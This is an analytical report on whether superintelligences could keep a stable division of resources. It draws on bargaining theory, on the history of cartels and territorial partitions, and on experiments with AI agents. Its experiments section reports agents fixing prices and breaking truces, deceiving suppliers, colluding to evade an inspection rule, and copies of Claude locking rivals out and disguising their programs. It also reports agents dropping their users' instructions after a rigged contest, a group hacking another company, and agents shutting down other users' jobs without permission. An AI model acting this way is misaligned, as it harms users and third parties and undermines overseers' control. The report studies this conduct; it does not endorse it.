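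A less rigid rule would limit the damage. Suppose B thinks 66 units is a fair share for A, and accepts a demand for 75 only half the time. A then expects 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 56 = 65.5 units from demanding 75, slightly less than it would get by asking for 66. This removes the reward for greed, and an honest disagreement about fairness leads to war only half the time. However, A has to believe that B would risk a war even when accepting would leave B one unit better off than fighting would.

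The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* first suggested that each side could avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. He still thought the proposal might have a narrower use in stopping a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

### Enforcers, inspections, deposits and reputation

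Superintelligences could also bind themselves by changing what happens to a system that breaks its promise. Each way of doing this requires verifying something different.

| Means | What someone has to verify | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| A jointly built successor or enforcer | That it has no hidden loyalty to either side, and that each side hands over the power it promised | Both sides, while they build it and transfer power |
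| Hardware inspection | Where the chips are, what they run and whether others exist | Each side's inspectors, or sealed devices that both sides helped to build |
| Hostages and deposits | What the deposit is worth to its owner, and whether a breach has happened | A holder that both sides trust |
| Reputation | Who broke the agreement, and whether it was an accident | Others that might deal with the offender later |

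A merger leaves no separate parties to break the deal. A jointly built enforcer, like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, lets both systems continue to exist, and it need not be stronger than the two combined. If A and B each have 40 units of power and the enforcer has 20, then whichever system attacks has 40 against the 60 held by the other system and the enforcer together. But if A doubles its power while the others don't grow, it has 80 against their 60. The enforcer would therefore have to limit each side's growth or keep pace with it.

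An enforcer could also join A in return for a larger share. *Conditional Recall* raises this problem for mediators in general, because they may have interests of their own. The two sides would have to give the enforcer goals that no bribe could satisfy and build up its power in steps too small for either to gain by backing out.

Inspections limit what the two sides can do, whatever they intend. Chips are easier to count than algorithms are to detect, so inspections would work better if the agreement also limited the number of chips enough that even a large improvement in software could not give either side an overwhelming advantage.

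A deposit can remove the incentive to cheat. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma used earlier, encroaching raises a player's payoff by 2 if the other keeps to its share and by 1 if the other encroaches. If each side loses a deposit worth more than 2 when it encroaches, each does better by keeping the deal. A hostage works the same way. For example, A could build some of its most important data centers in B's territory, where B could destroy them. The best hostage is worth much more to its owner than to its holder, who would otherwise be tempted to keep it.

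Reputation needs much less equipment but has done worse in experiments. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma and scored the average payoff from 0, when everyone defects, to 100, when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Reputation, with the records of a partner's earlier partners | 23 |
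| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation, though repetition and reputation do so only if the players are likely to play again. Contracts and mediators worked best, but the experiment carried them out automatically. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents cooperated better with enforced contracts than with ordinary trading. AI agents can evidently use contracts well when someone else enforces them, but superintelligences would have to enforce their own.

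### A breach that happens only once

The most dangerous breach of a division agreement is an attack that destroys the victim, so that it cannot respond. If there are only two systems, concern for reputation does little to deter such an attack, because nobody is left to shun the attacker. It helps more when there are several systems, if the survivors can identify the attacker and are strong enough to punish it.

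A deposit would have to be very large to deter an attack. Suppose A and B have 50 units of resources each, and a surprise attack by A would certainly succeed but destroy 20 of the 100 units. A would end up with 80 units, a gain of 30, so it would have to put up a deposit of more than 30 of its 50 units. B could not hold the deposit, because A would get it back by eliminating B. A neutral holder would have to be able to keep the deposit from A after B was gone, which would require much the same power an enforcer would need.

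Program equilibrium matters so much here because it relies on reading code, not on retaliation. But a single mistake could be fatal. Suppose B expects 40 units if it attacks now, 50 if it keeps the peace and A is honest, and nothing if A betrays it. B should keep the peace only if it is at least 80 percent sure of A. If attacking were worth 48 units, as in the earlier first-strike example, B would need to be 96 percent sure. Today's models are nowhere near that sure of one another, and a hidden computer could make even a perfect reading of A's code worthless.

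A jointly built enforcer combined with hardware inspection therefore looks like the most promising arrangement. The two sides can design the enforcer to be easy to check, and can check it before it has any power, which they cannot do with a rival that already exists and has its own secrets. An enforcer could also stop an attack in progress, instead of relying on punishment afterwards.

The hardest part would be making sure that neither side had hidden enough hardware to overpower the enforcer. On Earth, two superintelligences might search each other's territory thoroughly. Between stars, any inspection report would be years old when it arrived, although an attack would also take years to arrive.

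## What past cartels and territorial partitions show

Companies and governments have often divided markets or territory when no court would enforce the deal. They could not read one another's code or build an enforcer that both sides trusted, so their record shows how long a division can last on self-interest and fear of retaliation. Because this evidence is about people, it applies to superintelligences only by analogy.

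### How long cartels last

Some cartels divide markets, while others raise prices or limit output. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compares dozens of earlier studies. The table gives some of the averages it collects.

| Sample | Cartels | Average duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| International cartels, 1920–1939, leaving out those the Second World War cut short | 28 | 3.7 |
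| International cartels, 1819–1964 | 23 | 3.8 |
| International cartels convicted in the 1990s | 42 | about 5 |
| Cartels in American antitrust cases, 1955–1997 | 1,348 | 5.4 |
| International cartels, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 |
| Legal Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 |
| Case studies of 19 industries | 50 | 14 |

Few cartels last for close to the average time. About half of those in the larger samples lasted less than five years, but between 12 and 37 percent lasted more than ten. In the case studies the median was six years, and a few very long-lived cartels pulled up the average. The De Beers diamond cartel went a century before its first breakdown.

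The averages also depend on which cartels researchers count. The interwar average rises from 3.7 years to 8.3 if it includes cartels that the Second World War ended. The interwar cartels are probably the closest comparison to superintelligences with no authority above them, because most were legal but could not ask a court to enforce their contracts.

Nobody knows how typical these cartels were. Most published estimates collected in *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* imply that authorities have uncovered only 10 to 33 percent of cartels since the Second World War. The rest may have lasted much longer, or collapsed before anyone noticed them. Historians also tend to write about cartels that survived long enough to leave records.

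### Why they end

Secret cheating ended fewer than 10 percent of the cartels in the case studies, although economists have traditionally expected cartels to fail because members cheat. New competitors ended just over a third, and disputes over how to share the market or the profits ended about a quarter. War accounted for 15 percent and legal action for a little over 10 percent. In the larger international samples, "cheating and disagreement" accounts for 24 to 59 percent of failures, but that category combines secret cheating with open disputes over shares.

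Sudden change is especially likely to break up cartels. Suslow's study of the period between the wars found that uncertainty about demand mattered more to a cartel's survival than industry structure or how the cartel was organized. In another sample, new technology was decisive in ending the rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate cartels. In Britain, collusion was most common in industries that were growing moderately, perhaps because very fast growth attracts newcomers and makes the future harder to predict. Self-improving superintelligences would be at the fast end of that range of growth.

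Cartels that last usually have a way to correct small imbalances before they turn into quarrels. Members of the citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995 shared their sales figures every month. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had fallen short. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with such a plan were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may be a symptom of a failing cartel as much as a cause.

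The same problem affects research on sharing information. Jun Zhou studied 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980. Those that exchanged private information and made payments based on it lasted no longer than the others. But firms choose whether to do this, and after Zhou corrected for that choice, the results were consistent with the practice helping cartels last.

Evidence on whether patience helps cartels last is mixed. The 2011 study found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. Levenstein and Suslow's later study of more than 500 American cartels, *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, found more break-ups when real interest rates were high. Both results fit the theory that impatient members are worse at keeping agreements.

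Law enforcement also shortens the lives of cartels. The 2011 study found that cartels became more likely to end, from any cause, after authorities stepped up their pursuit of international cartels in 1995. A recent cartel's lifespan therefore reflects enforcement as much as the members' ability to trust each other.

Many successful cartels formed only after an earlier attempt had failed. Swedish brewers formed a cartel in 1894 that lasted eight years, then a better organized one in 1906 that lasted fifty. They could learn from the first failure because all of them were still in business, but superintelligences could not count on all surviving a failed division.

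A division of markets can depend heavily on the threat of retaliation. The American company Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain regions to German bromine producers. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish a breach, and Dow began selling in those regions.

### Why a breach of territory is easier to see

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated policing a cartel as an information problem. Suppose a member secretly offers a discount to n customers, and a rival has probability p of learning about each offer. The chance that the rival learns of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent for ten customers, 63 percent for a hundred and almost 100 percent for a thousand. A member that wants to avoid detection therefore gives discounts to a few large buyers.

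The other members might still notice that they are losing customers, but that could be bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game of dice in which a player expects to lose about 15 of 50 rounds but loses 20. With fair dice, a result at least that bad happens about one time in 12. If the player loses 400 of 1,000 rounds, the dice are almost certainly unfair, but by then the cheat has been winning for a long time.

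Stigler thought the best remedy for secret discounts was to fix each company's share of the market, and that assigning every buyer to a single seller was almost as good. He noted that cartels had often done this by dividing the market geographically. His argument implies that a breach of territory should be easier to detect than a secret discount. If a region belongs to one company, any delivery there by another is a breach, so nobody needs statistics to tell cheating from bad luck.

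The data do not show whether this makes market-dividing cartels last longer. In four American samples, 26 to 35 percent of cartels used quotas or divided territories or customers, but Levenstein and Suslow's survey does not compare their durations with those of cartels that only fixed prices. Nineteenth-century American railroads provide one hint. Cartels in the South, where lines competed less directly, lasted five years on average, compared with 1.7 in the Midwest, though the comparison covers only five cartels.

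Two superintelligences that divided the Earth could similarly spot a factory on the wrong side of the border, but the border would not help either one notice that the other had found a better algorithm within its own territory.

### How ICI and DuPont divided the chemical industry

In 1929 Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) of Britain and DuPont of the United States divided much of the world's chemical business. *United States v. Imperial Chemical Industries*, a 1951 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes the arrangement in unusual detail because the judge had 3,700 exhibits, including the companies' private letters.

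The partnership began in 1897, long before ICI existed, when DuPont and other American explosives makers agreed with European producers, including ICI's predecessor Nobel, not to sell high explosives in each other's territory. They split the profits from much of South America equally. In 1907 DuPont and the Europeans replaced this agreement with one to exchange patents and secret processes. Each side would pay half of any increase in its profits, after a small allowance, to the other, which left little reason to compete. They canceled the new agreement when DuPont's lawyers warned that it was illegal, but the lawyers' letters show that both sides intended to keep acting as if it were in force.

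The 1929 agreement between DuPont and ICI was to last ten years. DuPont's exclusive territory was North and Central America, apart from Canada, Newfoundland and British possessions. ICI's was the British Empire, apart from Canada and Newfoundland. Formally, the agreement covered only licenses. But when DuPont licensed an invention to ICI, no one else, including DuPont, could use it in ICI's territory. Each license therefore shut the inventing company out of more of the other's market.

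The judge concluded that the patents were mainly a cover for the division. DuPont used only about 8 percent of the patents it received, and ICI about 15 percent. After fifteen years of exchanging hundreds of inventions, the companies calculated that their contributions differed in value by just $25,033. The judge did not believe this valuation was honest.

The companies were flexible about timing. DuPont kept its dye business in India at first, to put pressure on the German company I.G. Farben. In 1931 it turned that business over to ICI, and ICI gave up its dye business in the United States. Each paid for what it received. In Canada, Argentina and Brazil, where neither had exclusive rights, they set up jointly owned companies.

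DuPont and ICI also had to deal with inventions that did not exist when they signed their agreement. In 1937 they recorded an understanding that any doubtful product should count as part of the agreement, but that they would negotiate a separate price for an outstanding invention. DuPont offered ICI its synthetic rubber, neoprene, and waited years for ICI to decide whether to manufacture it. ICI took a license in 1941 but never made any. DuPont's president, Lammot du Pont, kept the work on nylon secret until the patents looked secure, then offered it to ICI in 1937, whether or not the agreement covered it. ICI in turn licensed its new plastic, polythene, to DuPont.

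The most serious dispute came from a shift in power outside the partnership. Germany's defeat in the First World War left buyers of German military powder without their usual supplier, and DuPont began selling to them. Nobel complained that Europe was its territory. DuPont's lawyer suggested treating the former German markets as neutral ground or as "spoils" of war that both companies could share. Neither company started a price war, and in 1925 they agreed that DuPont would have priority in one type of powder, and Nobel in another type and in TNT.

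The two companies cooperated for about half a century, through several agreements that they could hardly have asked an American court to enforce. A lawsuit that the US government filed in 1944 ended the partnership. The companies canceled or rewrote their main agreements over the next few years. In 1951 the judge ruled that they had illegally divided world markets, and the 1952 ruling in *United States v. Imperial Chemical Industries* was meant to end the agreement, prevent its revival and undo its effects. But an English court stopped ICI from returning its British nylon patents as the American judge had ordered, because ICI had already promised rights under them to another British company.

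### Two lines around the world

Governments have no such court above them. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Castile and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe that their sailors were starting to reach, along a north-south line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Newly found lands west of the line would go to Castile, and those east of it to Portugal.

Neither side could say exactly where the line was, because nobody could yet measure longitude accurately at sea. The treaty called for a joint voyage to mark it, but the voyage never took place. The treaty also set no boundary between the two halves on the other side of the world.

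That gap mattered when both countries reached the Moluccas, islands in what is now Indonesia that grew valuable spices. The Portuguese arrived in 1512, and a Spanish expedition originally led by Ferdinand Magellan arrived in 1521. Experts from both countries met in 1524 but could not agree on whose half the islands were in. Small Spanish and Portuguese forces then fought over them.

Spain and Portugal settled their dispute over the Moluccas at Zaragoza in 1529, although neither could determine whose half of the world the islands were in. Charles V, who ruled Spain and needed money for his wars in Europe, sold Portugal his claim to the islands for 350,000 ducats. The two crowns drew a second line east of the islands. Charles kept the right to cancel the sale by returning the money. By modern measurements, the Moluccas were already in Portugal's half.

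Both sides later crossed the lines. Spain began colonizing the Philippines in 1565, although the islands were on Portugal's side, and Portuguese settlers moved deep into Spain's side of South America. The king of Spain took the Portuguese crown in 1580, and the two empires shared a ruler until Portugal broke away in 1640. In 1750 the two countries formally gave up the Tordesillas line and agreed that each would keep most of the land it occupied.

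Outsiders did more damage to the division than Spain or Portugal did. France, England and the Netherlands had never agreed to it, and the Dutch began taking Portugal's posts in the Moluccas in 1605.

### Persia in 1907 and Eastern Europe in 1939

Britain and Russia competed for influence in Central Asia for most of the nineteenth century. By 1907 Japan had defeated Russia in a war, and Britain was more worried about Germany than about Russia. That year Britain and Russia signed a convention, without consulting Persia, dividing that country (now Iran) into a Russian zone in the north, a British zone in the southeast and a neutral zone between them. Russia also accepted that Afghanistan was outside its sphere of influence, and both promised not to interfere in Tibet.

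In 1908 a British company found oil in the neutral zone, which made the zone far more valuable than either side had expected. Russia sent troops into the north and took more control there than Britain liked, but Britain put up with this because it needed Russia against Germany. In 1915, when the two were allies in the First World War, Russia agreed that Britain could have most of the neutral zone, and Britain accepted Russia's claim to Constantinople. The convention lasted until January 1918, when it was renounced by the Bolsheviks, who had seized power in Russia and wanted different things from the government they replaced.

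On August 23, 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union publicly promised not to attack each other, and in a secret protocol they divided Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union would get Finland, Estonia, Latvia and eastern Poland, and a free hand in Bessarabia, then part of Romania. Germany would get western Poland and Lithuania. A month later, Germany exchanged most of Lithuania for more of Poland.

The balance of power behind the deal changed in June 1940, when Germany defeated France much faster than Stalin had expected and no longer had a large army to fight in the west. The Soviet Union took the Baltic states and Bessarabia that month, and northern Bukovina, which the protocol had not given it. In November the two governments discussed a wider division that would direct Soviet expansion toward the Indian Ocean. Stalin asked for more influence in Finland, Bulgaria and the Turkish Straits. Hitler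 never answered, and in December he ordered his army to prepare an invasion.

Germany attacked on June 22, 1941, after 22 months of the pact, intending to eliminate the Soviet Union. Soviet trains were still delivering goods to Germany that night. Hitler had wanted land in the east for years, so he may never have meant to keep the agreement. He also thought the Red Army was weak and would be harder to beat later, much like the declining side in Fearon's model. German planners expected to face about 200 Soviet divisions but had counted 360 by August, and the attack led to Germany's own destruction.

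### Rivals who divided Africa

The European partition of Africa shows that competitors can work together at other people's expense. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments agreed on rules for trade and for new claims on the African coast. A government that claimed a stretch of coast had to notify the others and establish some authority there. No African ruler took part. The Europeans settled most of the borders later, in separate treaties, and by 1914 they controlled about 90 percent of the continent.

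The European powers avoided fighting one another over colonies by trading claims or backing down. In 1890 Germany gave up its claims in Zanzibar in return for Heligoland, a small British island in the North Sea. In 1898 French and British troops met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and France backed down because it was weaker at sea and did not want a war. In 1911 Germany accepted French control of Morocco in return for part of the French Congo.

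This supports Ruthenis's prediction that strong rivals would make deals without consulting weaker parties, but weaker parties could sometimes resist. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from competing European suppliers, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent. The deals also did not stop the European powers from going to war with one another in 1914 for other reasons. Germany lost all its African colonies as a result, so the agreements dividing Africa did not protect its share from a war that began in Europe.

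### How the cases compare with the theory

The table compares the cases on three of the conditions for a stable division.

| Division | Could one side eliminate the other? | Could each side see a breach? | How they adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICI and DuPont | No | Usually, from sales in its own markets | Payments, joint companies and separate terms for new products |
| Castile and Portugal | Neither tried to until 1580 | Often not, because they could not locate the line | A cash payment and a second line |
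| Britain and Russia | No | Yes, for troops in Persia | A new split of the neutral zone |
| Germany and the Soviet Union | Hitler thought so | Yes for territory, but not for plans or reserves | One exchange of land, then failed talks |
| European powers in Africa | Not by fighting there | Usually, once they had agreed on borders | Exchanges of territory, including some outside Africa |

The shortest-lived division, between Germany and the Soviet Union, was the only one in which a party expected to destroy its partner in a single campaign. It also removed Poland as a buffer, so the two armies faced each other along a shared border. Britain and Russia, by contrast, left a neutral zone in Persia and kept Afghanistan between their empires. The theory would predict both differences, but five well-known cases cannot test it, because someone looking for failures could choose other partitions. Hitler's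 ideology may also explain the war better than any calculation about power.

New discoveries did less damage to these agreements than the theory might suggest. Nylon, Persian oil and the route to the Moluccas all changed what a division was worth, and the parties agreed on terms for each. But none of them let one side overpower the other within days, as a breakthrough in self-improvement might.

How long human cartels and partitions lasted is a poor guide to how long a division between superintelligences would last. ICI and DuPont took two years to settle their dispute over military powder, and the market changed slowly enough to allow it. Superintelligences could negotiate much faster, but the balance of power might change faster too. Companies and armies also could not copy themselves overnight, so each side usually had time to notice that the other was growing.

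Finally, none of these parties could check what the others intended. Soviet agents reported Hitler's invasion plan within weeks, but Stalin suspected a trick and did not prepare properly. A superintelligence that could verify such a report might deter the attack or strike first.

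## What experiments with AI agents show

Researchers can have AI agents divide the same market dozens of times and read the notes each agent made along the way, whereas a historical event like the partition of Africa happened only once. These agents are language models far short of superintelligence, and their goals come mostly from a few paragraphs of instructions, so the results are direct evidence about current models but only an analogy for superintelligences.

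### Two firms and two products

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a division agreement. Two agents managed rival firms that could each make products A and B. Each round, they chose how much of each product to make, and the price of a product was 100 minus half the number of units on sale. In the main setting, one firm could make A for 40 and B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs.

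The agents could not communicate. They saw results from up to 15 earlier rounds and kept private notes. Each game lasted 50 rounds, but the agents did not know this, so they could not plan to cheat in the last one.

Lin and colleagues measured division by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares, written as fractions. The sum is 0.5 if the two firms share a market equally and 1 if one firm has it all. In a run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both markets reached 1, as each firm left one product to the other and never went back. Consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 73 percent of its level under ordinary competition.

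Some specialization would happen anyway, because each firm makes one product more cheaply. But ordinary competition would give the cheaper firm only about 64 percent of the market for that product, for a score of 0.54.

Their formula also shows how strong the incentive was to break the division. A firm alone in its cheaper market can earn 1,800 a round. It could earn 2,000 for one round by entering the other market too, but only 1,444 a round once both firms competed in both markets. It should stay out of the other market if its discount factor is at least 0.36. If both products cost 50, the threshold is 0.69, the same as for the two hedge funds. GPT-4.1 also divided the markets in a run with costs of 49 and 50, where the threshold is 0.64.

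The experiment used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and each played against a copy of itself. Many of the models divided the markets, but only a few cut production enough to hurt buyers. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times in each main setting, too few to tell how often a division would fail.

The researchers think the agents stayed out of each other's markets because they expected retaliation. One GPT-4.1 agent did write a reminder to watch for it, but a Claude agent considered going back into a market it had left. The instructions also said that making little or none of a product might be justified, so some agents may have been following that hint. A better test would be to force one firm to enter its rival's market and see whether the rival retaliated.

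Later experiments have changed the number of firms and the rules. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by the older model GPT-4 sold a single product and kept its price above the competitive level in three experiments. If every firm had chosen its most profitable response to the others, prices would have reached the competitive level within six steps. This suggests that the market's complexity did not cause the high prices, though it doesn't prove that the agents meant to collude.

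*Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the two-product market experiment with models from several companies. It tests the agents with no rule against collusion, with a ban in their instructions, and with rules that an outside system enforces. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) writes that earlier work on this kind of market found that an enforced rule worked, while a rule in the prompt was unreliable.

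### Price agreements and the agents that broke them

Much simpler programs can learn to keep prices high. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues studied programs that learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. The programs ended up charging more than the competitive price without communicating. But Cahyono notes that this kind of collusion is fragile when a program is paired with a new rival, because each program has adapted to the rival it trained with.

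Language models can agree much faster, because they can negotiate in words. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes games in which three to eight agents with identical costs competed on price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent offered to coordinate "who covers which niches", which would have divided the market. When they had no private channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

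*emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a forum post, reports similar behavior in eight-round auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Every model tested used private messages to agree on minimum prices, and the groups enforced those prices.

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, gives a longer record of such agreements. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, tries to make as much money as possible, and can email its competitors. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes five games in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none.

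Agreements often failed in six games that Andon Labs reported in July. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also proposed dividing up the products. These counts aren't adjusted for how many truces each model made, so Opus 5 may have broken more partly because it made more.

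Dmytro Syzov (Дмитро Сизов), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, described one of the broken agreements. The agents all bought drinks for $1.50, and Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15. Sol then charged $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty, but management never intervened.

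A one-cent price cut was enough because customers could easily switch. If three machines share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns 65 cents per sale on a third of the sales. A machine that takes every customer at $2.14 earns 64 cents per sale on all of them, nearly three times as much in total. Opus could respond the next day because Sol's first move had not put it out of business.

By September, the latest models had stopped colluding. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion in four games, although all three models deceived their suppliers. Whether models make a deal evidently depends on their training as well as on what they would gain, so one generation's behavior is weak evidence of how the next will behave.

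### Collusion that outlasts its reason

The discount-factor calculations assume that each side keeps checking whether a deal still benefits it. Cahyono tested whether language models do this, using an inspection task instead of a market. Two agents checked each other's work and were allowed to accept it only after seeing a complete record. The records were too long to send, so an honest agent had to reject the work, but accepting it usually earned a reward. Once a pair had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono saved their history and restarted them from that point under different conditions.

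After the agents received notice that the rewards had ended, GPT-6-Luna pairs still broke the rule together in 56 percent of rounds, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite pairs in 97 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs in every round. This differs from the simple theory, under which a deal should end once it stops benefiting the agents. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion.

Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh one. Without the reward, the new agent never broke the rule, but its partner usually kept breaking it. With the reward, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 pairs that combined two different models. A superintelligence that replaced itself with a new version might similarly drop an agreement unless the new version inherited its memories or commitments. But these agents were colluding to evade a rule, not to divide anything, and neither could take the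 other's resources.

### Promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Nothing enforces their promises, and players can be eliminated.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tracked promises by four models, each of which played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from the messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35 percent, and Kimi K2 broke the largest, 51 percent. The table shows the percentage of each kind of promise that the models broke.

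| Model | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To attack together | To support another player's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

The first two kinds are the most like a division agreement because they require a player to leave others alone. Models also kept them much more often. But even if each turn carried an independent 10 percent chance of a breach, an agreement would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting ten turns.

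Some broken promises were probably mistakes. Between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders in the main tests were invalid, and support orders were especially difficult for them, so some promised support may have failed only because the model wrote the order incorrectly. Attacking a neighbor after promising peace is harder to explain as a mistake. The judges were also imperfect, and agreed 84 percent of the time in a check on 50 messages.

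A player's relations with the others usually worsened as it gained territory, which fits Millidge's expectation that weaker systems would turn against a leader. OpenAI's o3 was an exception and stayed on good terms with others as it grew. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships held it back. When they removed all communication, o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. A superintelligence that kept all its promises might likewise grow more slowly than a rival that broke some.

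In Diplomacy, players can be eliminated and the balance of power shifts, so it is closer to the superintelligence case than a pricing game. But the scoring gives a bonus for conquering the map early, and most of the opponents were small models. Duffy and colleagues did not vary how quickly power shifted, so their results can't show whether faster shifts cause more betrayals.

### When one agent could lock out the others

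Anthropic set up a conflict between three copies of the same Claude model on a shared computer, where they could shut each other out. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Over four hours, they disabled their rivals' accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own programs as someone else's.

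Anthropic ran 120 of these conflicts for each model. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent first locked out the others and then let them back in. Those agents gave up an advantage they could have kept, which theory would predict only if they valued something besides finishing their own tasks.

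In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict with a contest over which language performed best. The agent using Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favor Rust. The losers accepted the result even though it meant abandoning their users' instructions. The software could have only one language, so the contest worked more like Gatlen's lottery between two AIs than like a division.

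These truces give some reason for optimism, but the rivals were copies of one model, and many apologized to each other or asked for a human to step in. Two superintelligences with different values might do neither. An agent that was locked out also kept running on its own machine, even though it could no longer take part in the conflict.

### Cooperation without an agreement

In May 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack another company during an internal test. In an essay about the incident, the software engineer Sean Goedecke quotes one agent's private reasoning: "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit." The agent then considered that the group might find a method everyone could use. Goedecke concludes that, by default, current models help other copies only when it serves their own task.

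A single excerpt of reasoning cannot show what models generally do. A division agreement also does not require selfless cooperation, since each side can keep it out of self-interest. Goedecke's point may matter more within each superintelligence. If one side consists of a million copies with separate goals, its rival has to work out whether a promise from one copy binds the rest.

Agents that represent different people can also waste a resource even when a compromise is available. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios. Agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or the limited time to add changes to software before a release. In each scenario, the researchers compared separate agents for each user with one coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for two Claude models when the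 separate agents could communicate. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients seen on time with any displaced patient rebooked. The other two rows are percentages of the best possible value.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
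| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honored one user's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Much of the loss came from inaction and confusion. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. Groups where this happened usually got more valuable work done, but the affected users lost out.

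Clear rules helped the agents in the software task. When they knew the order of priorities and a lead agent announced which change to drop, they reached 97 percent of the best value, more than the coordinator did. The results support Dai's claim that a merged system would avoid some of the losses from bargaining, but they also show that separate systems can avoid much of that loss without merging. The agents were not trying to weaken each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would keep a deal that one of them could gain by breaking.

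Similar agents can also coordinate poorly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could complete eight requests in total. Agents with the same information tended to make the same choice, which left some capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the waste much more than giving all nine the same number.

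Kundu and colleagues found that most models cooperate more with players who think like them. That helps when both sides should do the same thing, such as refrain from attacking. But to divide the world, the two sides also have to take different things, and two superintelligences with similar training might both claim the same chip factory.

### An experiment with shifting power and elimination

A more direct test could use Fearon and Powell's model of shifting power. Two agents from different companies would divide a resource worth 1 point each round. After every round, the game would have a 10 percent chance of ending, which gives the agents a discount factor of 0.9. They could talk, propose shares or attack. An attack would eliminate one side and give the other the whole resource from then on, but each side would lose 1 point.

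Both agents would start with an equal chance of winning a war. The experimenter would then announce that B's chance was about to fall permanently, by an amount that varied between games. As in the earlier example, B should keep the peace if its chance will fall only to 45 percent, and attack if it will fall to 20 percent. At 30 percent, B should keep the peace only if it expects A to show restraint.

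In a comparison group, an attack would win only that round's resource, and the loser would stay in the game. If agents kept the peace in this group but attacked when they could eliminate each other, that would support the view that the threat of retaliation sustains these agreements. Other versions could hide A's growth from B, spread the fall over several rounds, add a third agent, or let both sides contribute to an enforcer.

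The experiment would need many more games than the Diplomacy study. If agents attacked half the time, about 29 percent of eight-game samples would have an attack rate of either 25 percent or less or 75 percent or more. With 100 games in each group, the experimenter could reliably tell an attack rate of 50 percent from one of 70 percent.

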